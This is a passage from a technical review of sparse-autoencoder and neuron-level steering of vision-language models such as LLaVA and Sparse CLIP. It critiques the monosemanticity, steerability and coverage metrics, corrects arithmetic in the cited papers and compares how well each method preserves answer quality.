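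The published version of the paper reports 82.8% agreement with the score. Agreement was 56.6% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The overall figure is an average that counts every gap size equally, and weighting each by the number of pairs tested would give about 81%.

### What a high score means

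The rescaling step puts CLIP's original units at a disadvantage. An SAE neuron outputs exactly 0 on most images, so most image pairs get zero weight. But a residual stream coordinate can be positive or negative, and a value in the middle of its range becomes about 0.5 after rescaling.

Suppose an SAE neuron and a coordinate both respond most strongly to the same 50 parrot pictures in a set of 50,000. The SAE neuron outputs 0 for every other picture, so its score is the average similarity among the parrot pictures. The coordinate gives each pair of other pictures a weight of about 0.25. There are more than a billion such pairs and only 1,225 pairs of parrot pictures, so the coordinate's score is close to the average similarity of the whole set. A person who saw only the top 16 images for each unit could not tell the two units apart.

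The published scores fit this explanation. The original coordinates in layer 22 have an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Measuring similarity with a small CLIP model instead of DINOv2 raises their average to 0.48. The large gap between SAE neurons and coordinates therefore partly reflects how rarely SAE neurons are active. The user study included some original units but reported agreement only by the size of the score gap, so it doesn't separately show how people rated those units.

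The best scores are also not typical of SAE neurons. In layer 22, the best neuron in a Matryoshka SAE 64 times as wide as the layer scores 1.00, but the average is 0.18. A neuron that responds to only two pictures would score 1.00 if the pictures were near-duplicates. The worst neuron in the same SAE scores −0.11, which would also be easier to explain if some neurons respond to very few pictures.

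Scores from different setups are hard to compare because the lowest realistic score depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applies the measure to an SAE inside Qwen2.5-VL, a newer vision-language model. At layer 15, the score is 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language. The paper concludes that single visual concepts are inherently harder for SAEs to learn. Supporting that conclusion would also require knowing the score that an unselective unit receives in each modality.

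### Clamping one neuron in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose image encoder is a large version of CLIP. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 14 × 14 pixel patches, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch vectors. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on the layer 22 vectors of two random patches from each ImageNet training image. Each vector has 1,024 coordinates, and the SAE has 64 times as many neurons, or 65,536.

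They placed the SAE between LLaVA's encoder and its projector and clamped one chosen neuron to the same value, α, on all 576 patches. The SAE's decoder rebuilt each patch vector from the edited activations, and the projector and language model then ran as usual.

The researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. They then raised the activation of neuron 39, which they had labelled "pencil" after looking at the images that activated it most. At low values, the poem was about love and mentioned the color white. As they raised the activation further, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Similarly, when they asked for the title of a scientific article, raising the activation of neurons for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows added elements of those images to the titles.

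The poem also shows that strong steering can make the model stray from the request. The user asked for a love poem, and the strongest setting produced one about pencils. A score that counted only mentions of pencils would therefore be highest for the answer that followed the request least.

In a second demonstration, the researchers lowered activations to remove objects from descriptions. One photograph showed a cutting board with knives and strawberries, and the other showed a laptop beside a pencil holder. As they lowered the knife neuron's activation below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out. It called the laptop a computer monitor before leaving it out too. The descriptions still included the cutting board, the strawberries and the pencil holder.

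SAE activations are normally zero or positive, so clamping the chosen neuron to a negative α subtracts the knife direction from every patch, including patches with no knife. Ablation, which sets α to 0, would only remove the neuron's contribution.

### One word for a blank image

The demonstrations cover only a few selected neurons. For a broader check, Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to say in exactly one word what an image showed, with and without one neuron clamped to 100. They used CLIP to score how similar each answer was to the 16 images that most activated that neuron, then compared the scores.

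The test had two versions. The first always used a white image as input and steered 1,000 neurons one at a time. The second used 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and steered only 10 neurons. For reference, the average similarity was 0.283 for ImageNet images paired with their correct class names and 0.185 for random pairs of images and names.

| Input | Before steering | After steering | Increase over the first value | Increase as a share of the reference range |
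|---|---|---|---|---|
| White image | 0.212 | 0.259 | 22% | 48% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 | 25% | 53% |

The paper reports a relative gain of 22% "within this range", meaning the range between the two reference values. This is a mistake that understates the result. The 22% is the gain relative to 0.212 (0.259 / 0.212 − 1). The range is 0.098 wide (0.283 − 0.185), so the gain of 0.047 covers about 48% of it.

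The gain on white images is too large to be sampling noise. The scores after steering have a standard deviation of 0.036, so with 1,000 neurons the standard error of their average is about 0.001. But the average doesn't show how many neurons raised the score when steered, because the same gain could come from a moderate improvement from every neuron, or from twice that improvement from half of them and none from the rest.

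The 1,000 neurons were also the first 1,000 in the dictionary, so they are not a random sample of a Matryoshka SAE's neurons. With the paper's default settings, the first 4,096 of the 65,536 neurons form a group that must reconstruct the layer without the others. In a separate experiment on photographs of plants and animals, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. Later neurons, which the test did not include, might therefore steer more precisely, or they might respond so rarely that LLaVA makes little use of them.

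Steered answers matched the neuron's images about equally well whether the input was a photograph or a blank page. This suggests that steering at a strength of 100 largely overrides the input, although the two tests used different numbers of neurons. Because the answers were only one word long, the photograph test can't show whether LLaVA would mention a pencil and still describe the rest of the scene correctly.

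A neuron with a high monosemanticity score may still steer imprecisely. The researchers report that a neuron for golden retrievers can make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, perhaps because the language model does not distinguish breeds as finely as the encoder does. Some neurons have no clear steering effect. The one-word test's score also depends on example images instead of a stated target. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the white image and the clamp but compares the answer with a text label for the neuron.

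### Keeping the prompt and the rest of the picture

The published version adds a test that measures some of the side effects. Pach and colleagues compared steering 100 SAE neurons to adding a difference-in-means vector for the same concept. They tested insertion by giving LLaVA ten varied requests, such as inventing a holiday or proposing a math problem, and removal by asking it to describe images. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the concept had appeared or disappeared and whether the rest of the answer was still right.

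| Result | SAE neuron | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| **Inserting a concept** | | |
| Concept appeared | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Prompt followed | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| **Removing a concept** | | |
| Concept disappeared | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated content kept | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The difference-in-means vectors inserted the concept slightly more often than the SAE neurons and removed it about as often, but they interfered more with LLaVA's ability to follow the prompt. When an SAE neuron inserted its concept, LLaVA still followed the prompt 87% of the time, compared with 67% for difference in means. These shares are the "both" row divided by the "concept appeared" row.

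SAE steering still failed to insert the concept in just over half of the answers. This failure rate is a more useful estimate of reliability than the pencil poem because it covers 100 neurons and requests unrelated to the concepts.

The table gives only one result for each method, but preservation also depends on steering strength. A weaker difference-in-means vector might have inserted fewer concepts but let the model follow more prompts, so a fair ranking would compare the methods at several strengths. The table also omits unsteered LLaVA. A 7-billion-parameter model may sometimes fail to follow a prompt even without steering, so the 85.8% figure doesn't measure how much steering reduced prompt-following.

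### The cost of inserting the SAE

Pach and colleagues did not test LLaVA on a standard question-answering benchmark with the SAE in place, with or without steering. Their one-word test compares steered answers with the model's "original answer", but it is unclear whether the SAE was also in place for the original answer, as a fair comparison would require.

The appendix doesn't give a reconstruction figure for the SAE used to steer LLaVA. The closest SAE it covers is a Matryoshka SAE of the same width at the same layer, which accounts for 76.6% of the variance. However, the researchers trained that SAE on class tokens and the steering SAE on patch vectors, which may be easier or harder to reconstruct.

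The missing figure matters because reconstruction error can affect steering as well as ordinary performance. *Beyond Interpretability* shows that, for its own method, the error in a steered vector depends on how much of the particular image's variance the SAE fails to reconstruct. Pach and colleagues trained their SAE on ImageNet photographs, which look very different from a blank white image, so the average reconstruction error over photographs might not predict the error in the white-image test well.

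Better reconstruction also comes with a lower monosemanticity score. On CLIP's last layer, SAEs limited to one active neuron per image had an average score of 0.37 but accounted for only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active neurons, they accounted for 74.9%, but the average score fell to 0.07. The researchers chose 20 active neurons as a compromise.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much reconstruction reduces accuracy in a simpler setting. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues replaced the class token near the end of a small CLIP encoder with an existing SAE's reconstruction of it. Average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 56.6% on six general image classification tests, and from 71.1% to 69.5% on six tests with finer categories. A vision-language model could lose more or less accuracy than this, because it reads hundreds of patch vectors instead of one summary.

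### Training the encoder to be sparse

Qin and colleagues avoid reconstruction by training CLIP itself to produce sparse vectors. Their two main changes are widening the encoder's final projection from 768 units to 55,296 and adding a ReLU so that no unit can be negative. They keep CLIP's usual training objective, which rewards the model for giving an image a higher similarity to its own caption than to other captions.

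Non-negative outputs encourage sparsity because the cosine similarity between two vectors with no negative entries can't fall below 0, and it reaches 0 only if they have no active unit in common. To separate a picture of a dog from a caption about a bridge, the model therefore has to represent them with different units. Qin and colleagues found that non-negative outputs worked better in small trials than adding an explicit sparsity penalty or keeping only the 512 largest activations, both of which made the model very sparse from the start of training.

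They trained two large models on 2.2 billion pairs of images and text. In the sparser model, Sparse+, 0.47% of units are active on average. They controlled the sparsity by capping the number that multiplies CLIP's similarities during training, but they can't fully explain why this works.

Sparsity had little effect on classification. Average accuracy on the six general tests was 75.1% for both Sparse+ and an ordinary CLIP model, and 75.6% for the less sparse model. Matching images with captions became less accurate. The first image retrieved for a caption was correct 45.5% of the time with the ordinary model and 41.8% with Sparse+. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, which lowers accuracy when a caption mentions several things. If so, such an encoder could also make it harder for a language model to describe a whole scene.

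The wider projection adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, so it is unclear whether sparsity or the extra parameters explain the gains. The method also requires training CLIP from scratch, whereas an SAE can be added to a model that is already trained.

Qin and colleagues measured interpretability with a related score called Clarity, the average similarity between all images that activate a unit above a low threshold, weighting all of them equally. On ImageNet, Sparse+ scored 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for two existing CLIP SAEs and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The dataset's score is close to the monosemanticity score of 0.48 for CLIP's original coordinates when a CLIP model judges similarity. This supports the view that the original coordinates score low because they are active on almost every image.

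### Ordinary performance of the sparse model

Qin and colleagues built a vision-language model by connecting the Sparse+ encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, through a small adapter network. They trained the adapter first, then the adapter and language model together on 2.5 million questions and answers about images. The language model therefore learned to use sparse vectors, whereas LLaVA's language model had never been trained on SAE reconstructions.

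They also ran the benchmarks that are missing from the LLaVA experiments. The table compares models built in the same way on three encoders.

| Encoder | MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | AI2D (diagrams) | TextVQA (text in images) | POPE (naming absent objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 39.6 | 67.2 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| Sparse | 40.8 | 66.4 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Sparse+ | 41.7 | 70.6 | 48.5 | 80.7 |

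The sparse encoders' overall scores match the ordinary encoder's, so a user can have steerable units without losing general performance. However, these scores were measured without steering, so they don't show how well the model answers other questions after someone changes a unit.

### Steering success and corrupted answers

Sparse CLIP also makes it easier to find the units for a concept. Its image and text encoders share output units, most of which respond to both images and text. An experimenter can enter the word "cat" into the text encoder, see which units it activates most and change those units for an image. Qin and colleagues used this to make their model describe a dog as a cat. They also suppressed the concept "password", as an example of keeping sensitive content out of an answer.

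They then tested steering on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The prompt asked for a short answer naming the main subject of the image. For each image, the researchers set the top K units for the correct label to 0 and the top K units for a randomly chosen wrong label to a fixed strength. They repeated this for different strengths and values of K. They used SBERT, a text-embedding model, to measure how close each answer was to the correct label and to the wrong one.

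The researchers treated abnormally long answers as a sign that steering had corrupted the model. They prompted it for a short answer, so a long one suggests that the language model has stopped responding normally.

As K and the strength increased, answers moved steadily away from the correct label. They also moved toward the wrong label, but corruption limited this effect. At high strengths, the risk of a corrupted answer rose sharply with the number of units changed, and answers drifted in unintended directions. The best compromise was a strength of 2.0 applied to only one or two units. That strength can't be compared with the 100 used in LLaVA, because the two systems' activations are on different scales.

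Movement toward the wrong label is stronger evidence of control than movement away from the correct one, because nonsense answers are also far from the correct label and can make suppression look more successful than it is. The test also suppresses one concept while boosting another. Answers moved further from the correct label when the new concept was stronger, which suggests that boosting caused some of the movement credited to suppression. Testing suppression alone would separate the two effects.

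Counting long answers is easy enough to do for all 50,000 images, but it catches only one kind of failure. If the experimenter boosts "cat" and the model answers "truck", the answer is short and fluent, so it doesn't count as corrupted. The prompt also asks only for the main subject, so a correct answer of "cat" doesn't show whether the model can still describe the sofa behind it.

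## Neurons that can be understood but not used for control

To steer LLaVA towards a concept, a user first has to find the SAE neuron that represents it. People usually label SAE neurons by looking at the images that activate them, but those images don't show how the model will respond when someone clamps the neuron. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni and colleagues scored neurons for interpretability and steerability in an SAE with the same design and layer that Pach and colleagues chose for LLaVA. Fewer than one in five of its 65,536 neurons were above average for both.

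### Labelling neurons automatically

The labels come from a method that Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, developed for image networks. It needs a set of images and a list of candidate words, and it has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every image with every word. A softmax turns the similarities into p(t|x), the probability that word t describes image x.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the experimenter records the neuron's average activation across each one.
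3. The neuron's label is the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

The score for each word t is

score(t) = Σₓ log[1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − log p(t)

Here m(x) is the assumed probability that image x is a true example of the neuron's concept. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most, lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for the rest. If CLIP gives a probability of 1 that the word fits an image, that image adds log 1, or 0. If the probability is 0, the top image adds log 0.002 (about −6.2) and the hundredth adds log 0.03 (about −3.5). The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the layer's neurons on average, so it penalises vague words that fit many of them.

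Kulkarni and colleagues use the winning word's score, from 0 to 1, as the neuron's interpretability score. A high score means that the word fits the neuron's top images unusually well, as measured by CLIP. They say the labels draw on activations across all images, but Oikarinen and Weng's settings use only the top 100.

The labels are often right, but far from always. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron's correct label is the name of its class. When the candidate words were the 1,000 class names, the method chose the right one for 95% of neurons. Hidden neurons have no predefined correct label, so the researchers judged the labels of 500 random neurons themselves and found a good match for 65.5%. They note that a single word can't describe a neuron with a complicated function.

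### How a wrong label hides an effective neuron

Kulkarni and colleagues measure steerability by comparing LLaVA's one-word answer in the white-image test with the label of the clamped neuron. A sentence-embedding model turns both into vectors, and the steerability score is the cosine similarity between them.

A low score can mean that clamping the neuron has little effect, but it can also mean that the label is wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to branches, and CLIP-Dissect labels it "bird" because most of its top images show birds in trees. If clamping it makes LLaVA answer "branch", the neuron gets a low score even though it controls the answer well. Differences in wording can also lower the score. In one published example, a neuron labeled "stone circle" made LLaVA answer "circle", which can't fully match the two-word label.

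The branch example is close to a real case. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used steering to produce a neuron's label instead of to test it. They added an SAE neuron's output direction to the image encoder's activity on a white image and asked the vision-language model what the image showed. For one neuron, the label based on the images that activated it most was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Under steering, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries.

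Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of error contextual bias. They looked for it in the 300 neurons whose steering labels most outperformed or underperformed their image-based labels at predicting the active parts of an image. When they drew a heatmap of the neuron's activation over each image, 125 of these neurons in InternVL3, one of two models they tested, had a steering label that described a background and an image-based label that described an animal. When they hid the inactive parts of the images instead, the number fell to 19. These neurons are extreme cases, so the rates don't apply to the whole SAE.

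Steering labels are not better overall than image-based ones. To test a label, the researchers used an image generator to draw pictures of it and checked whether they activated the neuron more than random photographs did. In Gemma 3, pictures drawn from steering labels did so 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 79.1% for image-based labels with heatmaps and 83.8% for labels that combined the top images with steering.

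The description a neuron produces when steered is therefore an imperfect guide to what activates it. Steering labels improved when the researchers used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 instead of the 4-billion-parameter one, so some of the mismatch comes from the language model that writes the description. The labels also depended on the neuron, since random directions of the same length gave much worse results.

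### The four groups

Kulkarni and colleagues divided the SAE neurons into four groups, counting a score as high if it was above the average for all neurons. They repeated the analysis on LLaVA-MORE, which combines the DINOv2 image encoder with the language model Gemma 2 9B, and on UnCLIP, which generates a new image from CLIP's encoding of an existing one.

| Group | LLaVA | LLaVA-MORE | UnCLIP |
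|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 18.84% | 19.82% | 11.88% |
| Interpretable only | 19.87% | 23.35% | 14.53% |
| Steerable only | 25.03% | 23.75% | 42.76% |
| Low on both | 36.26% | 33.07% | 30.84% |

The researchers conclude that most SAE neurons are not directly useful for explanation or control. The shares of neurons with high scores can't establish that, because "high" only means above average. If two unrelated scores were spread evenly around their averages, about a quarter of neurons would be high on both, however good or bad the SAE was.

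The appendix uses a different threshold for steerability, the average score of CLIP's own units at the same layer. That average is 0.173, compared with 0.232 for the SAE neurons. With this threshold, the share of neurons high on both interpretability and steerability rises from 18.84% to 29.14%, and the share low on both falls from 36.26% to 17.86%. Comparing against CLIP's units is more meaningful, but many of those units must also score above their average, so passing the threshold doesn't show that a neuron steers reliably.

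The table gives better evidence of how the two scores are related. In LLaVA, 49% of the interpretable neurons were also steerable, compared with 41% of the other neurons. A clear label therefore does little to predict whether a neuron can steer the model. The difference was smaller in LLaVA-MORE, at 46% and 42%. In UnCLIP, the relationship reversed, with 45% of the interpretable neurons steerable, compared with 58% of the others.

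Labelling errors can't explain the UnCLIP result, because its steerability score compares the generated image with the neuron's 16 top images and doesn't use the label. In LLaVA, a neuron with no suitable word in the candidate list is likely to get low values on both scores, which would make the two scores look more closely related than they are.

The appendix to Kulkarni and colleagues' paper suggests that the neurons low on both scores are more active than the paper's description of them as largely inactive implies. Only 4 of the 65,536 neurons never activate, and ablating a neuron from this group increases the reconstruction error about four times as much, on average, as ablating one that is high on both. *Beyond Interpretability* describes a similar mismatch in CLIP, where the SAE neurons that matter most for reconstruction are not necessarily the ones that help with classification.

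Language models show the same weak link between interpretability and control. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three text models and compared whole SAEs instead of single neurons. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the combined score from the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

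The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, so the more interpretable of any two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues then selected neurons by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words, a test that needs no label. This improved steering by 52.52% over an earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The selection itself may have caused part of that fall, since choosing only neurons with strong effects leaves less variation in steering to explain.

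### Which concepts the SAE covers

A user may also want to control a concept that no neuron represents. Kulkarni and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect with five lists of candidate concepts and counted how many concepts became the label of at least one neuron. The lists included Broden, a set of visual concepts that includes objects and simpler attributes, and the VLG-CBM and DECIDER lists, which come from earlier work on ImageNet.

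| Concept list | Concepts | Covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden | 1,197 | 1,153 | 96.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 4,729 | 3,445 | 72.8% |
| 3,000 common English words | 3,000 | 1,857 | 61.9% |
| DECIDER | 7,827 | 4,333 | 55.3% |
| 20,000 common English words | 20,000 | 5,596 | 28.0% |

The shares depend heavily on the word list. Many common words name nothing visible, so we would not expect an image encoder to represent them. Similar words can also match the same neuron. If "sofa" is always chosen over "couch", then "couch" is counted as missing even though the SAE has a neuron for it.

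Coverage can also be overstated. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron the best available word, even if the fit is poor, so a concept can count as covered because it was the least bad label for one neuron. The 96.3% coverage for Broden therefore doesn't mean that a user could steer towards 96.3% of its concepts.

### Pruning the SAE and adding chosen concepts

Kulkarni and colleagues propose a modified SAE, the CB-SAE, to deal with both weak neurons and missing concepts. CB stands for concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit represents a concept named in advance.

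They first add each neuron's interpretability and steerability scores, keep the 30,000 neurons with the highest totals and delete the rest. They then take a list of concepts that the user wants and remove those that the retained neurons already cover. Each remaining concept gets a new neuron, about 2,200 in total for LLaVA. The new reconstruction adds the contributions of the old and new neurons:

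v̂ = D′z′ + D_c top₅(c) + b, where c = E_c(v − b)

Here v is the layer's activity, z′ holds the activations of the retained neurons and D′ their output directions. E_c and D_c are the input weights and output directions of the new neurons, and top₅ keeps only the five largest concept activations. The retained neurons stay fixed while three losses train the new ones:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared error between v and v̂. It recovers some of the information that pruning removed.
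- The interpretability loss trains E_c so that each new neuron's activation follows CLIP's own estimate of how well its concept fits the image.
- The steerability loss passes v̂ back through E_c and compares the result with the same CLIP estimates. It trains D_c to write each concept in a form that E_c can read back.

The steerability loss tests whether another part of the SAE can recover the concept, without running LLaVA. Recovery doesn't guarantee that a language model will mention the concept. Adding this loss improved steerability by 2.9%.

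### Where the improvement comes from

The paper reports that the CB-SAE improves steerability by 14.5% on average. A breakdown for LLaVA shows which neurons contribute to this gain. The unit-vector score comes from a variant of the white-image test that clamps the chosen neuron to 50 and sets all the others to zero.

| Neurons | Interpretability | Steerability, unit vector | Steerability, white image |
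|---|---|---|---|
| All original | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Newly added | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Retained and added | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

Pruning accounts for the whole improvement. It raises the average unit-vector score from 0.198 to 0.263, and adding the new neurons lowers it to 0.261. The retained neurons score well because the researchers selected them partly for steerability, then evaluated the result with the same kind of score.

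Pruning does not make the retained neurons steer better. With every other neuron set to zero, clamping neuron j gives each patch the vector b + 50dⱼ, and pruning changes neither b nor dⱼ. Someone with the original SAE could get the same control by ignoring the low-scoring neurons. When the researchers pruned by steerability alone, the unit-vector score rose further, to 0.288.

The new neurons are useful because they represent concepts that the retained neurons lack, and they steer better than the discarded neurons they replace. A more informative test would compare the new neuron for each added concept with the closest neuron in the original SAE.

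The 14.5% figure also appears to contain an arithmetic error. It averages gains of 27.5% for LLaVA, 14.0% for LLaVA-MORE and 2.1% for UnCLIP. But LLaVA-MORE's two steerability scores rose by about 7% each, from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189. The 14.0% seems to be the sum of those gains instead of their average. Using the average reduces the overall figure to about 12%.

### Image generation and preserved quality

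The gain for UnCLIP was small. Its unit-vector score rose from 0.642 to 0.659, and its white-image score from 0.654 to 0.664. These scores are much higher than LLaVA's because they measure similarity between images, so the two sets are not comparable. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that the original SAE neurons often produced noisy images and the new neurons cleaner ones, but they show this only with examples.

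A concept that steers one system may not steer another. Across 1,329 concepts that had new neurons in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06. The systems use different versions of CLIP and were scored differently, which probably lowers the correlation, but the result is a reason to test a neuron in the system it is meant to steer.

In one test of ordinary performance, reported in the appendix, the researchers replaced CLIP's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 74.07% with the original SAE and 73.78% with the CB-SAE, so pruning more than half of the neurons and adding new ones lowered it by only 0.29 percentage points. When they pruned by steerability alone, accuracy fell to 70.99%.

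This test measures the effect of inserting each SAE without clamping any neuron, so it doesn't measure whether steering preserves quality. The steering tests can't measure that either, because they start from a blank image or set every other neuron to zero, which leaves no scene for the model to keep describing correctly.

### Using a language model's labels for images

Another way to avoid labelling visual neurons is to use an SAE that already has labels. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs that other researchers trained on a language model's activations on text. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE neurons.

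An ordinary projector can give image patches vectors that a text SAE reconstructs badly, which makes the labels unreliable for images. Kravets and colleagues therefore train a new projector and leave the image encoder, the language model and the SAE unchanged. The projector has to help the language model answer correctly and also keep the patch vectors easy for the SAE to reconstruct:

L = L_answer + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

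Here e is a patch's vector inside the language model, and the average covers all patches in the first five layers.

To check the labels, the researchers took the three most active SAE neurons at each layer and asked another language model whether at least one of their labels described something in the image. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the new projector roughly tripled the success rate. The test is lenient because a layer can pass with two of its three labels wrong.

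To remove an object, Kravets and colleagues subtract the output direction of the matching SAE neuron from the patches that show the object. To replace it, they add the direction for another concept to those patches. They tested both operations on 100 photographs, using human-drawn boxes to find the object's patches. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description included new false details, and 2 if it worked without them.

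The table gives average scores for models based on Gemma-2-2B and for two methods that steer the CLIP encoder. PatchSAE, which Kravets and colleagues adapted for steering, is an SAE trained on CLIP's patch vectors.

| Method | Image encoder | Remove | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
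| Text SAE, new projector | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text SAE, new projector | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

The paper's claimed gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement compare the last row with the better CLIP method in each column. Much of the difference comes from the image encoder. With CLIP, the new projector did worse than both older methods. DINOv2 keeps information about an object in the patches that show it, whereas CLIP often moves it elsewhere. The patch that most strongly activated an object's SAE neuron lay inside the object's box 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. The new projector also matters, because DINOv2 with an ordinary projector almost always failed.

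The comparison may also understate how well the method of Pach and colleagues works. Kravets and colleagues say that the method's SAE learned from CLIP's vectors for whole images, but Pach and colleagues used vectors for image patches to train the SAE that steered LLaVA.

Unlike the one-word test, this score penalises some side effects. The best model removed the object from 96 of the 100 descriptions, but 49 of those descriptions gained false details. For example, when the researchers removed a cat on a couch from one description, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Replacement worked in 87 cases, 28 of them with false details. A description that leaves out other true details can still score 2, so the test doesn't fully measure whether quality was preserved.

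The test covers only concepts the researchers chose in advance, so it doesn't show what share of the text SAE's neurons can steer the model. A text SAE also has no neurons for visual details that the language model doesn't represent.

Training the projector this way can affect performance without steering. The table shows unsteered scores for DINOv2 models, first with the ordinary projector and then with the new one.

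| Language model | GQA (questions about images) | POPE (naming absent objects) | LLaVA-Bench (following instructions) | MME (perception) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.5 → 42.1 | 72.5 → 74.9 | 39.2 → 41.1 | 942 → 881 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.4 → 47.3 | 83.0 → 82.0 | 41.0 → 44.2 | 1,171 → 1,086 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 → 51.6 | 78.5 → 83.3 | 36.6 → 42.6 | 1,015 → 1,175 |

The Gemma models improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others, while Llama improved on all four. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the extra loss helps some larger models learn to use images. However, Llama with the ordinary projector scored lower on GQA than the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, so part of Llama's gain may come from an unusually weak starting point.

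The number of layers in the extra loss controls a trade-off between performance and interpretability. In tests with DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, including more layers made the SAE labels match the images more often up to a point, but including every layer made the matches slightly worse again, mainly in the last layers. The researchers chose the first five layers because that setting stayed closest to the ordinary projector's benchmark performance and kept much of the improvement in the labels. They tried only a few combinations of layers and used the same setting for the other models, so a different choice might suit Llama or Gemma-2-9B better.

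## Scaling a model's own neurons to improve its performance on a task

Most of the SAE experiments above tried to add or remove a concept. Researchers have also changed native neurons, the units in a model's own feed-forward blocks, to make a vision-language model better at a whole task, such as answering questions or reading text in images. This approach avoids reconstruction error because it doesn't use an SAE, but it requires finding the few neurons that matter for the task among hundreds of thousands.

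### Neurons that turn images into words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that link images to words in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They connected GPT-J to an image encoder through a single linear projection and left GPT-J's own weights unchanged. The projection's outputs did not correspond to words that described the image, so the translation from image to words had to happen deeper inside GPT-J. They used a linear approximation of each neuron's effect on the output to estimate how much it contributed to a caption, then identified the words that its output vector promotes. They report that the neurons they found respond to specific visual concepts across images and causally affect captions.

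That estimate requires gradients, which are slow to compute in a large model. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, replaced it with a score that needs only the activations from an ordinary run. When the model is about to produce word w, neuron i's score is

sᵢ(w) = aᵢ (vᵢ · e_w)

Geva and colleagues used this same quantity to calculate how a neuron changes a word's probability, and it also does not account for later layers. As before, vᵢ is the neuron's output vector and e_w is the word's vector.

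In LLaVA, the top neuron for "church" in one photograph promotes "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". To test whether the same neurons recur across images, Pan and colleagues found the 100 highest-scoring neurons for the same word in each of five images. In LLaVA, more than 20% of them appeared in all five sets, compared with mostly under 10% for the gradient method. Part of this agreement arises because the score includes the term vᵢ · e_w, which is the same for every image and so favors the same neurons whenever the model outputs a given word.

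The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect captions by adding random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a word. In one example, the original caption described a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the "sky" neurons gave a fluent caption that didn't mention the sky, but adding it to the "tree" neurons gave repetitive nonsense. Adding noise to five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

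### Replacing one word with another

Pan and colleagues then replaced the noise with a deliberate edit that makes the model say a target word instead of a source word. For each of the top five neurons for the source word, they changed the output vector v to v′ by minimizing

a (v′ · e_source − v′ · e_target) + β‖v′ − v‖

The first term falls as the neuron promotes the target word more than the source word, and the second penalizes large changes. Gradient descent therefore moves the output vector in the direction e_target − e_source when the activation is positive.

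The edit changes weights instead of activations, so it persists, as fine-tuning does. It also gives the neuron a new output direction, which changing an activation can't do.

LLaVA originally described one photograph as a white cat sleeping in a tree. After the edit, it described a white monkey sleeping in a tree. When the target was "food", it wrote "a white food in a tree". Changing "cat" to "clock" also moved the object to a tree stump, so the edit did not always preserve the rest of the caption.

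In another example, the researchers computed an edit from "bird" to "cat" on one photograph and tried it on two others. It changed "bird" to "cat" in the description of the second photograph and left the description of the third, which had no bird, unchanged. We would expect this if the edited neurons are active mainly when the model is about to say "bird". The researchers give examples of the edit but no success rate. The method can also replace only one token with another, and many words consist of several tokens.

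### A neuron can be selective without being important

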